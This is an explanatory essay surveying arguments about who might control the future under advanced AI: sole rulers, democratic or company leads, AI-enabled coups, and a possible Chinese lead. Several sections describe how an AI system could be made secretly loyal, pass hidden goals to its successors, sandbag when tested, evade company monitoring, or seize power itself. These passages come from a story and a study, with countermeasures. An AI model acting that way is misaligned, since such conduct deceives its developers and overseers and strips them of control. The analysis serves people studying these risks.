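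But cooperation is hard to arrange. In the example, someone who kept their money while everyone else paid would have a satisfaction of about 755, well above 505. Forethought examined a voluntary contract that takes effect only if 90% of people sign. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.001% as much as their own projects, each signatory would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900 to them. But the contract would have only a 0.001% chance of succeeding, because everyone hopes that enough others will sign. A government that can tax people avoids this problem. Without one, or some voluntary arrangement that works, sharing power among 10 billion people does no more for the shared good than giving it all to a dictator.

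The result also depends on the kind of preferences people have. The table shows the share of all wealth that goes to the shared good. The first row is Forethought's example, and the others use small made-up numbers for other preferences Forethought considers.

| Preferences | One ruler | Many people acting separately | Many people cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra private projects and shared goods never lose their appeal | 0% | 0% | 99% |
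| Each extra dollar matters less, for private and shared goods alike (99 people) | 50% | 1% | 99% |
| Private wants have a limit (1,000 people) | Nearly 100% | 50% | 50% |
| People always give 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, satisfaction is √*x* + √*g*, where *x* is private spending and *g* is spending on the shared good. Each extra unit of private spending adds less satisfaction, so a lone ruler splits the money equally between the two. People acting separately each have much less, so they spend nearly all of it on themselves. In the third row, each person wants at most one unit of private goods, and there are 2,000 units in total. A lone ruler leaves 1,999 units for the shared good, while a group of 1,000 people leaves 1,000. The advantage of having one ruler almost disappears in a very rich world. With two million units, the group would give 99.95% to the shared good.

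The last row may describe how people behave now, since people who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought rarely give a larger share of their income. Forethought still takes the first row seriously, because very rich people will have already satisfied every want that has a limit. Whether a single ruler would fund less than a cooperating public therefore depends on what people would want at levels of wealth nobody has experienced.

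A public might also jointly fund things that are worthless or harmful. People could agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave vast regions of space as nature reserves. Nationalists who value their nation's benefit a hundred times as much as the universal good would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue for sharing power because a larger group is more likely to include someone with the right values. Like Greenblatt, they think people who care about doing good everywhere could get an outsized share of the distant galaxies. As a rough guess, if one person in a thousand is altruistic in this way, altruists might make up one in a hundred of those with unlimited wants. They could then control about 1% of the distant resources, while a ruler chosen at random would have a 0.1% chance of being an altruist. Trade could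 increase altruists' influence further. In an earlier book, MacAskill put the value of surviving futures below 1 point out of 100, and these arguments about agreement and trade helped raise the estimate to between 5 and 10.

Sharing power creates a risk that a sole ruler mostly avoids, because groups with different values can threaten one another. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If suffering counts for much more than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value that cooperation creates. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied this risk closely, so the case for many rulers is weaker for people who prioritize preventing suffering.

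Even a dictator might fund shared goods because of a speculative idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is big enough, it contains many beings who reason much like the dictator but are too far away to meet or influence. The dictator's choice is evidence of what they chose, so choosing the shared good suggests that they have probably chosen it too. Each of their contributions to it would count for the dictator, whereas their private projects would be worthless to the dictator. In Forethought's example, this would be enough to favor the shared good if similar reasoners who share the dictator's moral values outnumbered those who share the private ones by more than 5 billion to one. The dictator would also have to treat such evidence as a reason to act, which many people don't, and Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree about how large the effect would be.

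### Whether secure rulers would be kinder

People living under a dictator may care more about censorship, prison and torture than about distant galaxies. Autocrats use all three partly to stay in power, so a ruler whose position AI had made permanent would have less reason to use them. Hadshar lists this among the arguments that a future with extremely concentrated power might turn out all right, but does not find it especially compelling, because rulers also act from spite or fanatical belief. The Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, wanted to remake society as well as control it.

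A ruler whose power is secure also has fewer reasons to behave well. One who took power with good intentions would be tempted to abandon them whenever other people's interests became inconvenient, and would face no consequences for doing so. If a ruler needs neither repression nor cooperation, how people fare depends almost entirely on what the ruler wants, so the ruler's security helps them only if the ruler was cruel mainly out of fear.

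A ruler may also take a long time to feel secure. Someone who governs through AI systems could still worry that an engineer would alter them or a rival would build better ones. The period just after a takeover, when such fears are greatest and many opponents are still alive, could be as repressive as any past dictatorship.

The argument from abundance is stronger for keeping people fed and comfortable. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the people who decide how society uses its wealth will be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. If the $100 trillion in the model grew a millionfold, giving all 10 billion people $1 million each would use only 0.01% of it. Even slight goodwill could be enough, as with Greenblatt's misaligned AIs, and a human ruler seems more likely than an AI to feel some. But abundance would also make cruelty cheaper, and money cannot make up for the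 loss of free speech or a vote, which a ruler may refuse to grant however little they cost.

### Whether a tyrant would keep other people

The worst rulers might have no goodwill at all. The two commenters on Davidson's post who argued about whether an unconstrained Hitler would replace more than 95% of humanity also disagreed about what a tyrant would do once he had everything. The more pessimistic one said that people never feel their needs are met, so a tyrant would keep wanting more instead of turning to the needs of others. The commenter argued that nobody two hundred years ago would have called air conditioning a necessity, and that a billionaire today may see household staff as one.

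The more hopeful of the two had claimed only that tyrants would still want other people around, not that they would become generous. The pessimist answered that a tyrant who wants people to cower can make them. Being kept alive for that purpose might be worse than death. The more hopeful one also guessed that most people would choose human company over AI company, but admitted that today's chatbots are some evidence against this.

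They also disagreed about how much it matters whether a few people survive. The pessimist saw little moral difference between extinction and a small population with no power. The other thought the difference was enormous, because survivors might win back their freedom. If the tyranny could never end, most of that difference would disappear, though the survivors' own lives would still matter.

Another commenter doubted that a tyrant's cruelty would reach very far, because power-hungry people can have terrible wishes about what happens around them but rarely have strong views about other galaxies. Places the ruler sees directly might be bad, and places close enough to exchange messages with somewhat better, while most of the universe could be pretty good. In the long run, this would make even a vicious human ruler preferable to an AI that filled every galaxy with something worthless.

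Someone replied that many people have ugly opinions about how everyone should live, however far away. A ruler who wanted to live as long as possible could also use self-replicating probes to convert distant matter into stores of energy, which would keep the ruler alive until the universe ran down. In the moral public goods model, this is a private project that never loses its appeal, and a sole ruler devotes nearly all their resources to such projects. The hopeful picture therefore requires a ruler who has no use for the distant galaxies and would let other people settle them.

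## A company or a democratic country with a decisive lead

For one person to control the long-term future, somebody would first have to get far enough ahead in AI to overrule everyone else. In most accounts, a company or a country gets that lead. If the country is a democracy, or the company has to obey a democracy's laws, the result might be much better than rule by one person. In the United States, people have used this hope to argue for getting ahead as fast as possible.

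### Aschenbrenner's case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of the argument in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon ever built. He argued that the United States and its allies had to get it first, because a dictator who had it could conquer other countries and never lose power at home.

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition did not greatly outnumber it. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and tank sights. He thought superintelligence could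 produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's.

He also wanted a lead for safety. A country two months ahead of its rival could not risk pausing, but a country two years ahead could spend six months making sure its AI was under control. He thought a treaty was fanciful because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it. Once the United States was certain to win, it could offer to leave China and others alone and share the peaceful benefits if they accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

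Aschenbrenner wrote that he doesn't know what the right values are, and his case doesn't rest on Americans having better ones. He said he trusts democracies because they experiment, compete and correct their mistakes. This is a good reason to prefer a democracy to a dictatorship, but it also counts against any single winner, because a country that dominates all the others no longer has to compete with them.

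American officials now use much of the same language. A congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans, according to Mateusz's 2025 post on the case for racing, written for the research group Convergence Analysis. In September 2026 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC that "super intelligence is a national security issue", as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports. President Trump made him AI czar a few days later.

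China has moved more slowly than Aschenbrenner expected. He predicted an all-out Chinese effort to build more data centres than the United States and steal its algorithms. In early 2025 Mateusz found that the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one priority among many and seemed mostly interested in specific applications. According to *How the US wins against China*, a June 2026 opinion column in Semafor, Chinese AI laboratories had turned to low-cost technology instead of the cutting edge.

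The American government has also been unwilling to use its lead in the way Aschenbrenner hoped. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026. Clayton rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would carry on. If a government never considers its lead large enough to slow down for safety, extending that lead does not make the AI any safer.

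### Turning a military lead into control

Defeating an army is easier than controlling a country. Mateusz points out that the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq although it was far more powerful than its opponents. Iraq supports both sides of the argument. In 1991 the coalition only wanted Iraqi troops out of Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power. When the United States later tried to decide who governed Iraq, its better weapons helped much less.

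Mateusz's more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where at most a few hundred people live with stone-age tools. They have violently driven off everyone who tried to make contact. A modern army could kill them all, but nobody has found a morally acceptable way to impose their will on the islanders.

Superintelligence might remove some of these difficulties. Occupying armies give up partly because their soldiers die, voters at home lose patience and local people refuse to cooperate. Robot soldiers would have no families at home to mourn them, and robot workers could replace local people who went on strike. The moral objections would remain, but they only restrain people who care about them.

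Aschenbrenner thought a country with a lead of a couple of years could overcome even nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find hidden submarines, drones the size of mice would sabotage missiles, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. These methods would have to work almost perfectly the first time anyone used them, and a rival that saw such an attack coming might strike first.

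### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might be able to dominate the world without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers whether the leader in AI could come to produce nearly everything. Davidson calls the post speculative and its conclusions tentative.

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If they all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on building more workers, who produce more output. Growth might then speed up as an economy gets larger, although most economists do not expect a significant acceleration. Davidson uses the equation

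*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. At any moment the growth rate is *k* times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose the leading country produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output and all the others together produce 40. The leader doesn't trade with the others, and *k* is 0.005 a year, so the leader starts out growing at 30% a year and the others at 20%.

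| Years passed | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 2 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 3 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 3.3 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Soon afterwards the equation gives infinite output, which is impossible, so some physical limit would have to slow growth. But by then the leader would already produce almost all of the world's output, even though the rest of the world would be nearly three times as rich as before.

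The leader needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, so if it stopped trading, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might raise its share above half. Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (American output is now about a third of everyone else's. Multiplying that ratio by eight gives eight to three, or 73% of the total.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

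Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. To make advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if its output then doubled every year, it would return to its earlier level in about 19 months. A leader could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

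Davidson is less sure how to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader. Discovering a technology is harder than imitating it, which is partly why Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Copying might become easier if the leader sold its AI abroad. German workers could follow instructions from American AI systems to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more in Germany. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American companies would have a strong reason to sell their AI abroad.

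A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that spying would become much harder once AIs did the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could get hired. The commenter thought that even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a large head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. This reply addresses theft, but not the German robots, which German companies would have bought legally.

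To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales, and might have to exclude friendly democracies too. Davidson thinks this would conflict with many American values. An American-led group of countries might exclude authoritarian rivals by extending today's controls on chip exports. A small group that had seized power in a coup might exclude everyone else, because obedient AIs would let it run the whole economy.

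Members of a winning alliance might also worry about being outgrown next. If 51 people out of 100 outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared belief in democracy could hold an alliance together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. Overall, Davidson is unsure whether the United States or its alliance would reach 90% of world output.

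### First claims in space

A country with a huge economic lead could make it last by claiming resources in space. Otherwise, the others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology and stopped growing. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so almost all of it is available only in space. If a country claimed 90% of the solar system while it had 90% of the world's output, it would keep its advantage after everyone else had the same technology. It's less clear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the solar system. That depends on whether those who arrive first can keep others out.

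The United States is already far ahead in getting to space. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, launched more than 80% of the mass that reached orbit in 2025 (Pethokoukis, 2026, *SpaceX and the economics of space*). It has almost 10,000 satellites, compared with a few hundred for China, and in June 2026 China still had no reusable rocket, according to Semafor.

Forethought's November 2026 podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* discusses how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Being first could bring further advantages, because useful orbital slots are scarce, frequent launches give more chances to learn from mistakes, and a country with robots in space could build things there without launching them from Earth. Parrack and Davidson ask whether the United States could use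 these advantages to "pull up the ladder" and lock its rivals out.

Rivals could jam or hack the satellites, blind or damage them with ground-based lasers, or attack the launch sites. So a lead in space would still depend on defending places on Earth. Dominance in orbit might even break nuclear deterrence, for example if interceptors in space could destroy missiles after launch. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but refrain from using it.

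If Parrack is right, American restraint would do much to keep the US from turning its lead into control. The same restraint might stop a democracy from occupying other countries with robots or shutting its allies out of trade. Someone who had taken over the democracy from within would be less likely to feel that restraint.

### Whether the leading country would stay democratic

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to do the same. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines what could happen when AI systems that are better than the best human experts can replace soldiers and officials.

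The most visible danger is military AI that is loyal to one leader. Requiring military robots to obey the head of state would seem reasonable, since the head of state is usually the formal commander of the armed forces. Suppose a country buys such robots in a hurry because war seems close, and their makers train them to follow both the law and the president's orders without specifying which takes priority. In some situations, the robots would then carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

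It would be hard to design military robots that refuse only the orders they should refuse. Current military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for staying within the law. An autonomous soldier would need to judge for itself whether an order was legal, perhaps during a constitutional crisis in which courts and officials disagreed. Commanders might also not trust a machine that could refuse their orders.

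AI systems could also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve the army or government that bought them while working for somebody else. The most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. If AIs did most of the company's research, the executive could use them to make the next generation secretly loyal without any employee finding out. Each generation could then do the same to its successor, until one of them designed or ran weapons. Even if an army tested the system carefully before buying it, that might be too late. In 2025, Forethought judged that it would still be very difficult to do this to a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, but expected advances in AI to make it much easier.

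A small group might not need loyal AI in the army if it had exclusive access to the world's best AI. It could use that AI to plan political strategy, find gaps in constitutional safeguards, break into military systems or develop weapons. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI greatly accelerated research, the internal models could become far more capable than the public ones in that time. Fewer people inside the company would also use the best models, because AIs would have replaced many researchers. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so the group might need to control only part of the military.

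These dangers also make one another worse. Someone with exclusive access can more easily hide a secret loyalty, and a secretly loyal AI can pretend to be less capable when anyone else uses it. Forethought notes that plotters could also use an AI that only appears to share their aims, and succeed for a while before the AI seized power itself.

Forethought believes that countermeasures could make the risk very low if people start early. AI companies could audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their best AI with several independent groups. Governments could buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that nobody controls enough of it to stage a coup. A leader determined to take power might remove some of these protections. But many leaders might consider a coup only if it looked easy, and even powerful people benefit from rules that stop their rivals from seizing power.

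A coup in the country that leads in AI could give the plotters control of the rest of the world too, so a democratic lead carries some risk of human takeover. People who score such a lead highly are assuming that the country will stay democratic. Suppose, for illustration, that a democratic country's lead is worth 30 points if it stays democratic, and a dictator's rule is worth 5. The lead is then worth 27.5 points if the chance of a coup is 10%, and 17.5 if the chance is 50%.

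### How likely a chief executive is to become dictator

Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have guessed how likely the head of an AI company is to become dictator by using AI, if the world avoids an AI takeover. Their guesses range from 2% to 20%, and would be higher if they included takeovers by a small group. Someone who thinks AI takeover has a 20% chance would multiply these figures by 0.8 to get an overall chance of 1.6% to 16%. At the top of that range, dictatorship by the head of an AI company is nearly as likely as AI takeover.

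The guesses accompany a story in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025). The head of a fictional company, OpenBrain, fears that the government will push him aside. He has a version of the company's AI that never refuses requests and keeps no record of them, and he uses it to make the company's future AIs secretly loyal to him. The government soon sets up a committee to oversee the company, but the AI advising the committee is already loyal to him.

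The committee and the AI persuade the president to merge all American AI projects into one, which removes the rivals whose AIs might have exposed the chief executive. The AI then writes his speeches, promotes flattering news about him and undermines his opponents. Eventually he makes the decisions, though the president keeps the title. Elections continue, and people live in peace and prosperity, but Kastner warns that the outcome could be far worse.

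The story assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they want but cannot reliably check what those goals are. Kastner admits that these assumptions are in tension. The story also requires one company to have a commanding lead and a chief executive willing to seize power. If alignment were so hard that the government had to coordinate a slowdown, its inspectors would be inside the company, making such a plot less likely. Kastner thinks an appropriately concerned government could prevent the plot, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. The government could require AI companies to reveal more about their work and set up tamper-proof monitoring of all their staff, including the chief executive.

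One reader of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that such subtle manipulation could make a large difference. The reader guessed that it would multiply the executive's odds by at most ten, from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. The reader added that TikTok could have biased what its users saw, but could never have put a pro-Chinese candidate in power. Kastner replied that the AI could tailor its influence to each person, and that the executive was already famous and powerful. Another commenter pointed out that the AI in the story was supposed to be wildly superhuman at politics. The reader had missed this, and agreed that such an AI probably could do it. So they mostly disagreed about how good at politics AI will become, and nobody in the thread had strong evidence on that.

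Another reader worried that an AI capable of secret loyalty could also secretly pursue any other goal, since staying loyal in secret already requires it to evade the company's monitoring and pass hidden goals to its successors. Kastner also notes that an AI serving the executive would look the same from outside as one that was only using him. His attempt at a human takeover could therefore cause an AI takeover, and Kastner hopes this risk might deter some people from trying.

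### A company or a government in the lead

Both a company and a democratic government could lose their lead to one ambitious person, but they start from different positions.

| | Company | Democratic government |
|---|---|---|
| Legal checks | The courts, the government and its own board | The courts, the legislature and elections |
| Right to rule | None | Comes from its own citizens, and nobody else |
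| Force | None, unless it builds weapons or gains control of the army's | Armed forces and police |
| People with a say | Owners, directors and senior managers | More than 200 million eligible voters in the United States |

A company would have to do more to turn its lead into control of the world. Davidson considers whether one could outgrow everyone else. Suppose it had the only advanced AI and somehow acquired $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it in nine months, before a competitor caught up, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that, soon after AI reached human level, capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

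Davidson later decided that an intelligence explosion could make faster doubling more plausible, but still considered this outcome unlikely. The government would have strong reasons to stop a company from acquiring so much industrial power. But a company might be better than a country at refusing trades that helped others catch up, because it would be easier to coordinate.

A government already has an army, so a president who wanted to seize power could skip many of the steps a company would need to take. But a president's actions are more visible than those of a chief executive, who can often give orders without anyone outside the company knowing. Judges, legislators and voters also have a recognised right to object to what a president does.

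If nobody abuses the lead, a democratic government looks clearly better than a company. It represents far more people and can tax them to pay for moral public goods, which a sole ruler may never fund. In Forethought's model, a few hundred million people could fund these goods if each person valued private projects a few million times as much as the shared good, but not if they valued them a few billion times as much.

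Combining a company's AI with a government's army would remove many of the checks on both. Forethought therefore advises against putting all AI development into one project unless necessary to reduce other risks. In Kastner's story, the merger strengthens the chief executive. It is safer for the government to remain separate and monitor the company, as long as the government's experts and AI can see what the company is doing.

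In 2026 the American government has gained more control over AI companies, mostly without new laws. In June the White House limited what Anthropic could export because it was worried about Chinese access, according to Semafor. That month, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the government might become a part-owner of AI companies. By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). In August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and lawmakers were criticizing its strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

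The administration relies mainly on the companies for safety. It has cancelled a requirement that they share safety test results with the government, and it is trying to block state laws on AI. In late September Trump and the companies' leaders signed a 308-word voluntary agreement. It calls for safety protocols and internal teams to monitor the companies' work, but AP reported that the administration had not said how this would work. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law". The companies also promised to work with independent auditors and keep their AI from hacking into other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

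The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, coordinates the government's work on AI. Clayton chairs it, and it reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the force has told AI companies to report incidents. Its review of AI's risks and existing law should be complete in February 2027.

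These measures make it harder for a chief executive to act without the government noticing. But most of them depend on the president's discretion, so they do much less to restrain a president. If the White House decides who may use the most capable models, it could keep them for itself, and Forethought counts exclusive access among the main causes of AI-enabled coups. Restricting dangerous models has a legitimate purpose, and none of this is evidence of a plan to abuse them. Still, laws that gave Congress and the courts a role would protect against a takeover by either a chief executive or a president, whereas a voluntary agreement between the two relies on the people most able to attempt a takeover to prevent it.

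The lead in space has a similar problem because it belongs mostly to one company, SpaceX, which also owns the AI company xAI. The American government could depend on SpaceX for both its rockets and some of its AI.

### Everyone outside the leading country

Other countries might do well materially. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and leave foreign governments alone. Amodei, in a 2024 essay that Mateusz discusses, proposed that democracies offer the benefits to more and more countries in return for support for their strategy to promote democracy. Aschenbrenner's deal doesn't include this political condition.

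Competition inside the leading country would also affect how the gains are divided. In Davidson's example of American AI in German factories, a single American company could charge enough to take most of the profit. If several companies competed for the business, the Germans might keep most of it. A merger of American AI projects could therefore make foreigners poorer even if nobody in the United States intended to harm them.

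Money would not give other countries a say. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* warns that power may concentrate among those who control AI models, chips and data centres, threatening other countries' sovereignty, particularly the European Union's. A country that relies on foreign AI to run its hospitals, banks and army could not easily refuse a demand from the government that controls the supply.

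Other countries have more influence while the leader still needs them. The United States depends on ASML for the machines that make advanced chips and on China for rare earths. Semafor cites an estimate that breaking China's hold on the rare earth supply would take $360 billion to $450 billion of investment worldwide by 2030. That is expensive now, but an economy that doubled every year could easily afford it. Countries that want guarantees would do better to negotiate them before the leader can manage alone. Parrack and Davidson likewise think the American advantage in space could shape a bargain with China even if no race for space begins.

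Once the leader can manage without others, they have few ways to hold it to its promises. Davidson suggests that the United States might be able to commit credibly to respecting other countries' sovereignty, and that AI could make some kinds of commitment more reliable. Without such a commitment, an election could make matters worse, because a new president might cancel the last one's promises.

Elections in the leading country protect foreigners only indirectly. Britain extended the vote to more of its people several times in the nineteenth century while it ruled India, which elected no members of Parliament. But a free press can report what a government does abroad, opposition parties can object, and voters may care about people in other countries. Someone in Kenya or Brazil would have better prospects under a government that had to listen to such voters than under a dictator, though neither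 government would need their consent.

These protections may be too slow. Hadshar suggests that elections could have little influence if progress is very fast, because so much would happen between them. At ten times the historical pace, a four-year presidential term would contain forty years of technological change. A government could build an army of robots and claim much of the solar system in that time. Voters could then elect a different government, but it would inherit the robots and the claims and might not want to give them up.

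## An authoritarian state that reaches superintelligence first

People who discuss an authoritarian state reaching superintelligence first nearly always mean China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for an American lead, describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled laboratories pursuing frontier AI. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 and lets no other party compete for power.

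The worry is about that system of government, not about Chinese people or culture. The forum writer who expects most beings to fare reasonably well in a future dominated by the party uses Taiwan to separate the two. Taiwan shares China's cultural heritage but is a democracy, and the writer thinks it does much better on liberalism, pluralism and openness to new moral ideas. The comparison shows that Chinese culture and democracy are compatible, but not how much of the difference comes from government, because Taiwan is also richer and has relied on American protection. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei adds that the people most likely to suffer from the party's use of AI are the Chinese themselves, who have no voice in what their government does.

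### How far behind China is

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and public documents that the centre has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye work with the research group Epoch AI, which measures capacity by how many Nvidia H100 chips would do the same work.

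By that measure, Horinger had the equivalent of 81,000 chips in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, while its *Colossus 2* gives 1,112,000 for the American site. Horinger used 18% as much power as Colossus 2 to do 7% as much computing, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, less than 8% of what Colossus 2 should have in early 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, Horinger is a little over two years behind Colossus 2.

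The gap in chip production is even wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in Southeast Asia, but the US government recently tightened its rules on such rentals.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. One likely reason is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. In September, Mozilla estimated that open models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind the frontier. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag could grow to nine months as distillation gets harder. On one broad index,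 the best public American model scores 65 and the best Chinese model 47, although a recent change to the index widened the difference slightly.

China has an advantage in electricity. It generated 2.4 times as much as the United States in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. But Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap power can't make up for missing chips. Qian also doubts that returning scientists will close the gap. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

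A Chinese lead in the next few years therefore looks unlikely, though this doesn't affect how bad one would be. China could still matter despite being behind. If an intelligence explosion sped up progress tenfold, a nine-month lag would equal seven and a half years at the old pace, but the United States would gain that advantage only if it reached the explosion first and kept its methods secret. One forum commenter thought the largest strategic gains might come from automating factories, where China has a better chance, though winning there would be less decisive and less permanent.

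### Why most people might live fairly well

The forum writer is not American but has many American friends, and wonders whether preferring an American lead just reflects personal circumstances. To check, the writer goes through the usual objections to the Communist Party from a fairly utilitarian point of view, where democracy and human rights matter only for their effects on welfare.

China persecutes Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities. In a future with trillions of people and digital minds, the writer expects the vast majority to be culturally Han Chinese, like most people in China today. The Communist Party might have assimilated the minorities, perhaps brutally, or largely left them out of its space colonies. Their persecution this century, though deeply tragic, would then have affected a tiny share of everyone who ever lived, unless the party found new groups to mistreat. If one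 digital mind in a thousand were a victim, a population of trillions would include billions of victims.

The writer also tentatively agrees that secure rulers would repress people less, since tiny drones could stop violence as it began. But authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when secure, and free speech may be worth little if it can't change anything.

Another common objection is that central planning makes countries poor. No planner has managed to gather and use everything that millions of buyers and sellers know, but a superintelligence might come close. The writer expects it at least to avoid catastrophes like the Great Leap Forward, the industrial campaign that led to a famine around 1960. One reader replied that the economy might also become so much more complicated that markets would still work better. Another expected many separate AIs to make the decisions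 but to share the values of one central AI, because conflicting aims are wasteful. That reader expected the same under any government, so an American-led economy would become less pluralistic too.

### What such a future might miss

The writer expects average welfare to be fairly high but still concludes that an American lead would be better. The best futures may look very different from the present, and reaching them could take a lot of moral change. Over the past few centuries, people have come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. The writer's impression is that most of these changes began in the West and reached China later, if at all. Western countries also seem more likely to extend their concern to more animals, which could matter enormously if the future contains vast numbers of animals or digital minds. The writer concedes that American factory farming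 is awful too.

China came last of 24 large countries in charitable giving, at 0.03% of GDP compared with 1.44% in the United States. The writer gives this little weight because the two economies and cultures are so different, and cares more about who would hold power. One or a few party leaders would probably keep power in China. Liberal democracies seem much better at taking new ideas seriously. If there are moral truths, they are probably strange and unlike any current ideology, so a society that allows open argument is more likely to find them. If there are none, most people might still prefer the results of a more open debate.

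Where moral ideas began seems to matter less than whether people can act on them. A Chinese leader with a superintelligent adviser could learn in an afternoon everything Western philosophers have written. But if the party's hold on power were secure, citizens could not pressure it to act on any of those ideas. The argument also depends on how much better the best futures are than a merely pleasant one.

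One reader was torn and might slightly prefer a future dominated by the party, despite their family's history with it. This reader said belief in eternal divine punishment is more common in the West, so the West's moral influence could be terrible as well as good. However, a survey that another participant had helped run found more support for such punishment in China. The reader also doubted that Western government would last after AI transformed the economy, and thought Western subcultures might break away, found space colonies with vast computing power and live by their own rules.

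Pluralism makes it more likely that somebody will pursue the best use of resources, but also that somebody will pursue a horrifying one. A single government could prevent both, so the reader's preference makes most sense for people who care more about avoiding the worst futures than reaching the best, provided the government doesn't cause the horrors itself. The reader's main point was that both countries' futures would be incredibly risky if the transition came soon.

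### Whether the party would keep control of its AI

A country that reaches superintelligence first may still lose control of it. The forum writer expects a Chinese lead to make AI takeover more likely, because most research on misaligned AI comes from the West and fewer people in China seem to understand the danger deeply. Since China is now behind, any lead it gained would probably be narrow, and both countries would be racing recklessly. The United States might get far enough ahead to slow down for safety, though the writer isn't sure it would. The Chinese government could end competition among the country's AI companies by merging them, which might leave more time for safety work, but the writer thinks this effect is relatively weak.

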